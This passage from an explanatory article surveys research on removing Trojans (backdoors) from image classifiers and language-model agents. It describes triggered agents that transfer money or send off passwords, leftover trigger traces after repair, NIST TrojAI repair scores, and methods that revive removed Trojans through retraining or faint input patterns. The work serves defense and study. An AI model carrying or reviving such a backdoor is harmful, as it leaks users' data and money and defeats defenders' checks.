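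Removing the Trojan with the internet address trigger affected the others least, and in one model a Trojan triggered by French still transferred money every time. A defender who has found and removed one Trojan can't assume that the others are gone too.

#### What remains inside the model

One version of the second step trained the agent to say that it had noticed the defender's trigger and then continue the user's task. The three models that Huang and colleagues describe still announced the trigger every time but no longer performed the action. An agent can therefore lose the malicious behavior and still recognize the trigger.

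The same may be true of the attacker's Trojan. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model with a method that estimates which words each layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers. After it, the model gave a normal answer and words from that answer dominated, but words related to the original trigger were still among the top ten in some layers. The researchers present this single example as an illustration. Whether an attacker could use what remains to restore the Trojan is unknown.

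### Why the results differ so much

How well a Trojan survives retraining depends partly on the Trojan itself. In Zhan and colleagues' comparisons, Trojans tended to survive better if the model had learned them more firmly or if their gradients aligned with the clean ones, as the formula for a single training step predicts. Attack success before retraining is a poor predictor of survival, because it can't exceed 100 percent however firmly the model has learned the Trojan.

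The content of the clean data probably matters as well. Training on German questions with English answers quickly removed a Trojan that produced German, and training on refusals of harmful requests removed one that complied with them. In both cases, the training data included inputs on which the model was likely to do what the attacker wanted even without the trigger, so its errors on them would have been large. No ordinary question leads a model to write gibberish, and the gibberish Trojan survived. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and one result doesn't fit it. Souly and colleagues removed a Trojan for harmful requests from Llama 3.1 by training it on 100,000 harmless questions.

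The evidence on model size is mixed. Trojans survived better in larger models in *Sleeper Agents* and in the work of Hu and colleagues, who expect models much bigger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, though their largest had only 4 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size in only one of their attacks, and the Trojans in Zhan and colleagues' agents survived most often in the middle-sized model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared many attacks and defenses under the same conditions and also found that attacks don't become steadily more effective as models grow.

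Small differences in how an attacker trains a Trojan can determine whether it survives the defense. Huang and colleagues took five Trojans that still worked between 54 and 77 percent of the time after the defender's first step. They planted the same triggers and actions again, using training examples written by a different language model. Before the defense, both the original and the new Trojans worked every time. The first step erased four of the five new ones, and the researchers don't know what about the examples made the difference.

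## How far a defender can know that a Trojan is gone

A defender who has retrained a model would like to know that

- the trigger no longer works,
- the mechanism behind the Trojan is gone from the weights, and
- the Trojan will not return.

A trigger can stop working while the neurons that detect it remain, so disabling the trigger doesn't prove that the Trojan is gone. Even a network with no trace of a Trojan can acquire one if someone later trains it on poisoned data.

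Most of the experiments so far tested only whether the trigger still worked. The company with the face recognition network can't run that test because it doesn't know the trigger.

### What a test with the trigger can establish

Suppose researchers try the trigger on 300 inputs after retraining and it never works. If the true attack success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. It equals 5 percent when

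$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A Trojan that succeeds more than about 1 percent of the time would work at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests, so the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent.

If an attack fails in all $n$ trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is roughly $3/n$. Liu and colleagues used 152 trigger images, so they could not have shown that the rate was below about 2 percent even if every attack had failed. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

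The limit applies only to the trigger the researchers tested, on inputs like theirs. For example, if a white square fails to activate a Trojan in 300 tests, that provides no evidence about whether a pair of sunglasses would activate one.

An attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed even at a low rate, as Hu and colleagues' tests showed with 32 attempts per prompt. The figures in the table hold only if the attempts are independent.

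| Remaining attack success rate | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 35 |
| 5.9% (the 2017 experiment) | 45.6% | 99.8% | 12 |

In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the software agent with 7 billion weights still sent off the passwords in 2 of 100 cases after all the clean training. With only 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as 6 percent. Even a low rate matters, because an attacker can try many times by putting the trigger in 100 code files.

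Repeated attempts with the same image aren't independent, because an image classifier always gives that image the same answer. An attacker with a copy of the repaired network can therefore test thousands of images in private and then use one that works.

### What a defender can measure without the trigger

A defender can measure clean accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the Trojan is gone. Zhan and colleagues trained two versions of their 7-billion-parameter agent on the same clean data, after strengthening the Trojan in one of them so that it would survive. Both versions then solved 9.0 percent of a standard set of software problems, but the trigger worked 20 percent of the time in the ordinary version and 76 percent in the strengthened one.

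A defender could also plant their own Trojan, retrain the model and check whether that Trojan is gone, but the attacker's Trojan may still be there. In the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the defender's Trojan always ended with a success rate of 2 percent or less, but in five of those runs the attacker's Trojan stayed at 5 percent or more.

A defender can also run a Trojan detector on the retrained model, but a weakened Trojan may be harder to detect. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from the TrojAI program on models whose Trojans worked less reliably than usual. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well as before. For large language models, the four best detectors had separated clean from Trojaned models perfectly in the original test, but on 12 models with weaker Trojans their performance varied widely, and the worst did no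 better than guessing. These Trojans were weak from the start, so the results may not hold for Trojans that retraining has weakened.

### Scoring repairs in the TrojAI program

TrojAI's score for repairs, the share of attack success removed times the share of accuracy kept, is called Fidelity. For Liu and colleagues' 2017 experiment, it comes to

$$\frac{99.2 - 5.9}{99.2} \times \frac{96}{98} \approx 0.94 \times 0.98 \approx 0.92$$

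Zhu and colleagues use the word "fidelity" for a different formula, so their figures aren't comparable.

Repairs with the same score can leave a defender in very different positions. A repair that removes a Trojan completely but loses 8 percent of the accuracy scores 0.92. So does one that keeps all the accuracy and lowers attack success from 100 to 8 percent, which still gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

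The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. It trained clean and Trojaned models and withheld examples with and without the triggers. Each team submitted a program that took a model, with no indication of whether it had a Trojan, and returned a repaired version. NIST then measured attack success and accuracy on the withheld examples. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score.

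#### Language models

NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes the round for language models. The 21 hidden test models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. NIST had trained the Trojans to work about 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time. The programs had one hour of computing time per model and no access to the 100 test prompts for each. NIST released only one clean model and one Trojaned model for practice.

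Reese and colleagues show the leaderboard with seven entries. Accuracy here is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Entry | Fidelity | Attack success after repair | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.52 | 66.3% | 57.8% |
| 2nd | 0.51 | 58.6% | 52.3% |
| 3rd (the program's example entry) | 0.45 | 76.1% | 59.1% |
| 4th | 0.45 | 77.3% | 58.9% |
| 5th | 0.42 | 75.5% | 55.4% |
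| 6th | 0.30 | 40.5% | 25.1% |
| 7th | 0.22 | 58.3% | 23.4% |

Even after the best repair, the triggers worked about two thirds of the time. The Fidelity of 0.52 looks better than that because it includes clean models, which score 1 if left untouched. The MMLU averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had Trojans and nine did not. An untouched Trojaned model scores 0, so a program that did nothing would have scored 9/21, or about 0.43. The fifth entry scored slightly lower. The sixth reduced attack success the most, but its models scored about 25 percent on MMLU, the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

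The leaderboard doesn't list the methods, so these scores may reflect other kinds of repair as well as retraining. One of the teams, from the research institute SRI, developed Tele-LoRA, which doesn't retrain the suspect model. A separate small network takes the model's activity on clean sentences as input and predicts the weights of an adapter that should suppress the Trojan.

#### Image classifiers

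Repairs of image classifiers scored much higher. Reese and colleagues give the best Fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. The best repair, also by SRI, used a second network instead of retraining the classifier. This network compares the classifier's activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects it if necessary. The network had to learn this from examples of clean and Trojaned classifiers, which were plentiful. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 288 models in this round's training set, compared with two for the language models.

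With the correction in place, attacks succeeded only 7 percent of the time. But the classifier's weights were unchanged, so the Trojan would work again if anyone ran the classifier without the correction. Fidelity can therefore be high even when the Trojan is intact.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that after a repair, defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean."

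### How easily a Trojan comes back

Researchers who know the trigger can test for remains of a Trojan by training the repaired network on a few examples with the trigger and measuring how fast it relearns the behavior. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers repaired with five methods, including FST, which they had proposed a year earlier. They trained each repaired network for five epochs on 1,000 images, most of them clean. The images with the trigger numbered less than 1 percent of those the attacker had used, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 network with a poisoning rate of 5 percent.

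All five methods reduced attack success to a low level, but further training quickly raised it again in every case. The average recovery was about 85 percent for FST and 82 percent for a pruning method. Networks that had never had a Trojan barely learned the Trojan from the same training, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made relearning easier. This fits with the traces of the trigger that Huang and colleagues saw inside a repaired agent.

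Sha and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022. They used super-fine-tuning, their schedule of high and low learning rates, to remove a visible-patch Trojan from a CIFAR-10 network, and then trained the network on the attacker's poisoned data again. Attack success returned to 93.5 percent within two epochs, while a clean network needed seven to reach a similar level. When 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, repaired networks needed three to six epochs and a clean one needed 15.

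Some repairs lasted better than others. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the Trojan's success rate after three epochs was 2.3 percent in a network repaired with super-fine-tuning and 76.3 percent in one repaired with another method.

Sha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the original Trojan and can retrain the repaired network. Such an attacker could also plant a Trojan in a clean network, so relearning the old one a few epochs faster helps them little. Fast relearning is more dangerous when the defender does the training. If the company updates its network every year with new staff photographs, a few mislabeled pictures of the spy might bring the Trojan back.

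#### Reviving a Trojan without changing the weights

Min and colleagues also revived Trojans by changing only the inputs. They trained a small generator to add a faint pattern to each image, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 255. They trained it to make the repaired network respond to the altered image as the retrained, Trojaned version would respond to the original.

These patterns raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points across the five repair methods on images that already contained the trigger, but had little effect on images without it. Testing with only the original trigger would not have revealed this weakness, because the trigger no longer worked on its own.

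Min and colleagues first produced patterns that fooled clean networks too, so they added a penalty for fooling a network whose Trojan they had removed using the real trigger. The resulting patterns failed on clean networks. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns reactivate the old Trojan rather than exploit a weakness that any network has, but the evidence is weaker because the penalty trained the patterns to fail on a network without the Trojan.

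An attacker would normally need a copy of the repaired network to train the generator. Min and colleagues trained the generator on a network repaired with one method and used it against networks repaired with other methods. These attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time on average.

#### Repairs that last longer

One kind of repair did resist relearning. Min and colleagues trained networks on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and the Trojan stayed weak when they tried to revive it. In CIFAR-10 networks with a poisoning rate of 5 percent, average attack success was 1.3 percent after the repair and 2.2 percent after the revival attempt. This doesn't prove that the Trojan's mechanism was gone, because the networks may have learned to ignore the trigger while keeping part of that mechanism. The repair also requires knowing the trigger.

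To explain the difference, Min and colleagues moved the repaired weights in a straight line back toward the vendor's. With the repair that used the real trigger, attack success stayed low until the weights were about 80 percent of the way back. With the other repairs, it rose above 20 percent once the weights were more than halfway back. Those repairs had apparently left the weights too close to the vendor's, as Wei and colleagues also found for ordinary fine-tuning.

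Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, uses triggers that the defender reconstructs from the model. At each step, the defender temporarily moves the current weights $\mathbf{w}$ toward the vendor's weights $\mathbf{w}_0$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w} + \rho\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_0 - \mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}_0 - \mathbf{w}\|}$$

Here $\rho$ sets the length of the move. The Trojan is stronger at $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$, so images with the reconstructed trigger and correct labels produce larger errors there. The defender computes the gradient at $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ and applies it to $\mathbf{w}$, which moves $\mathbf{w}$ further from the vendor's weights.

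After this repair, attempts to revive the Trojan brought average attack success to between 3.7 and 5.0 percent on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the average was 7.5 percent, with 14 percent for the trigger that adds a different faint pattern to each image. The repair also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 73.1 to 68.2 percent. It depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger, and a defender can't check whether the reconstruction is good.

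### What theory can guarantee

No set of tests can cover every possible trigger, so a general guarantee would need a mathematical proof. No guarantee for retraining can cover every attacker, because an attacker can build some Trojans to survive further training, as Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists showed in 2022.

#### Removing a Trojan without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 work on blind defense offers a different kind of guarantee, which covers Trojans that nobody can detect. It holds only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, which face recognition isn't known to have, and only if the suspect model is right on most ordinary inputs.

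The guarantee comes from the same trick as in the addition example, where the user disguises the question with a random number. If the correct answer is a linear function $f$, then for any $r$

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

Suppose also that the inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock. If $r$ is random, then $x + r$ is just as random, even when the attacker chose $x$. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of all inputs, the chance that it is wrong on $x + r$, $r$, or both is at most 2 percent. A majority vote over five rounds brings the error below 0.01 percent.

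The result holds for every $x$, including inputs with triggers that nobody has thought of. No amount of testing could establish this. But the result covers only the answers the user receives, and the suspect model still contains its Trojan.

#### When a defender could reconstruct the trigger

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data, a defender who has the weights and enough labeled examples can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs set off the Trojan.

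The proof rests on the fact that the attacker's own training had to teach the network this rule from examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, can run the same training and get a network that has also learned the rule. If the Trojan misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of inputs with the trigger and goes off on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the reconstructed rule is wrong on at most

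$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[\text{trigger}] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[\text{no trigger}]$$

of the inputs. With misses of 5 percent, false activations of 1 percent and triggers in half the inputs, that is 3 percent. Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to a network through poisoned labels either.

Kaneko tested Trojans with triggers that depended on a secret key, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the key was simple, the Trojan's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the key was designed to make the rule unlearnable.

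The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko places the 2022 work by Goldwasser's group outside its scope. It also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a Trojan. The hardest requirement for a real defender to meet is having labeled trigger examples. Kaneko suggests these could come from attempts to provoke bad behavior or from investigations after an attack. The company with the door would probably have to discover that its network was letting the spy in before it could collect any examples.
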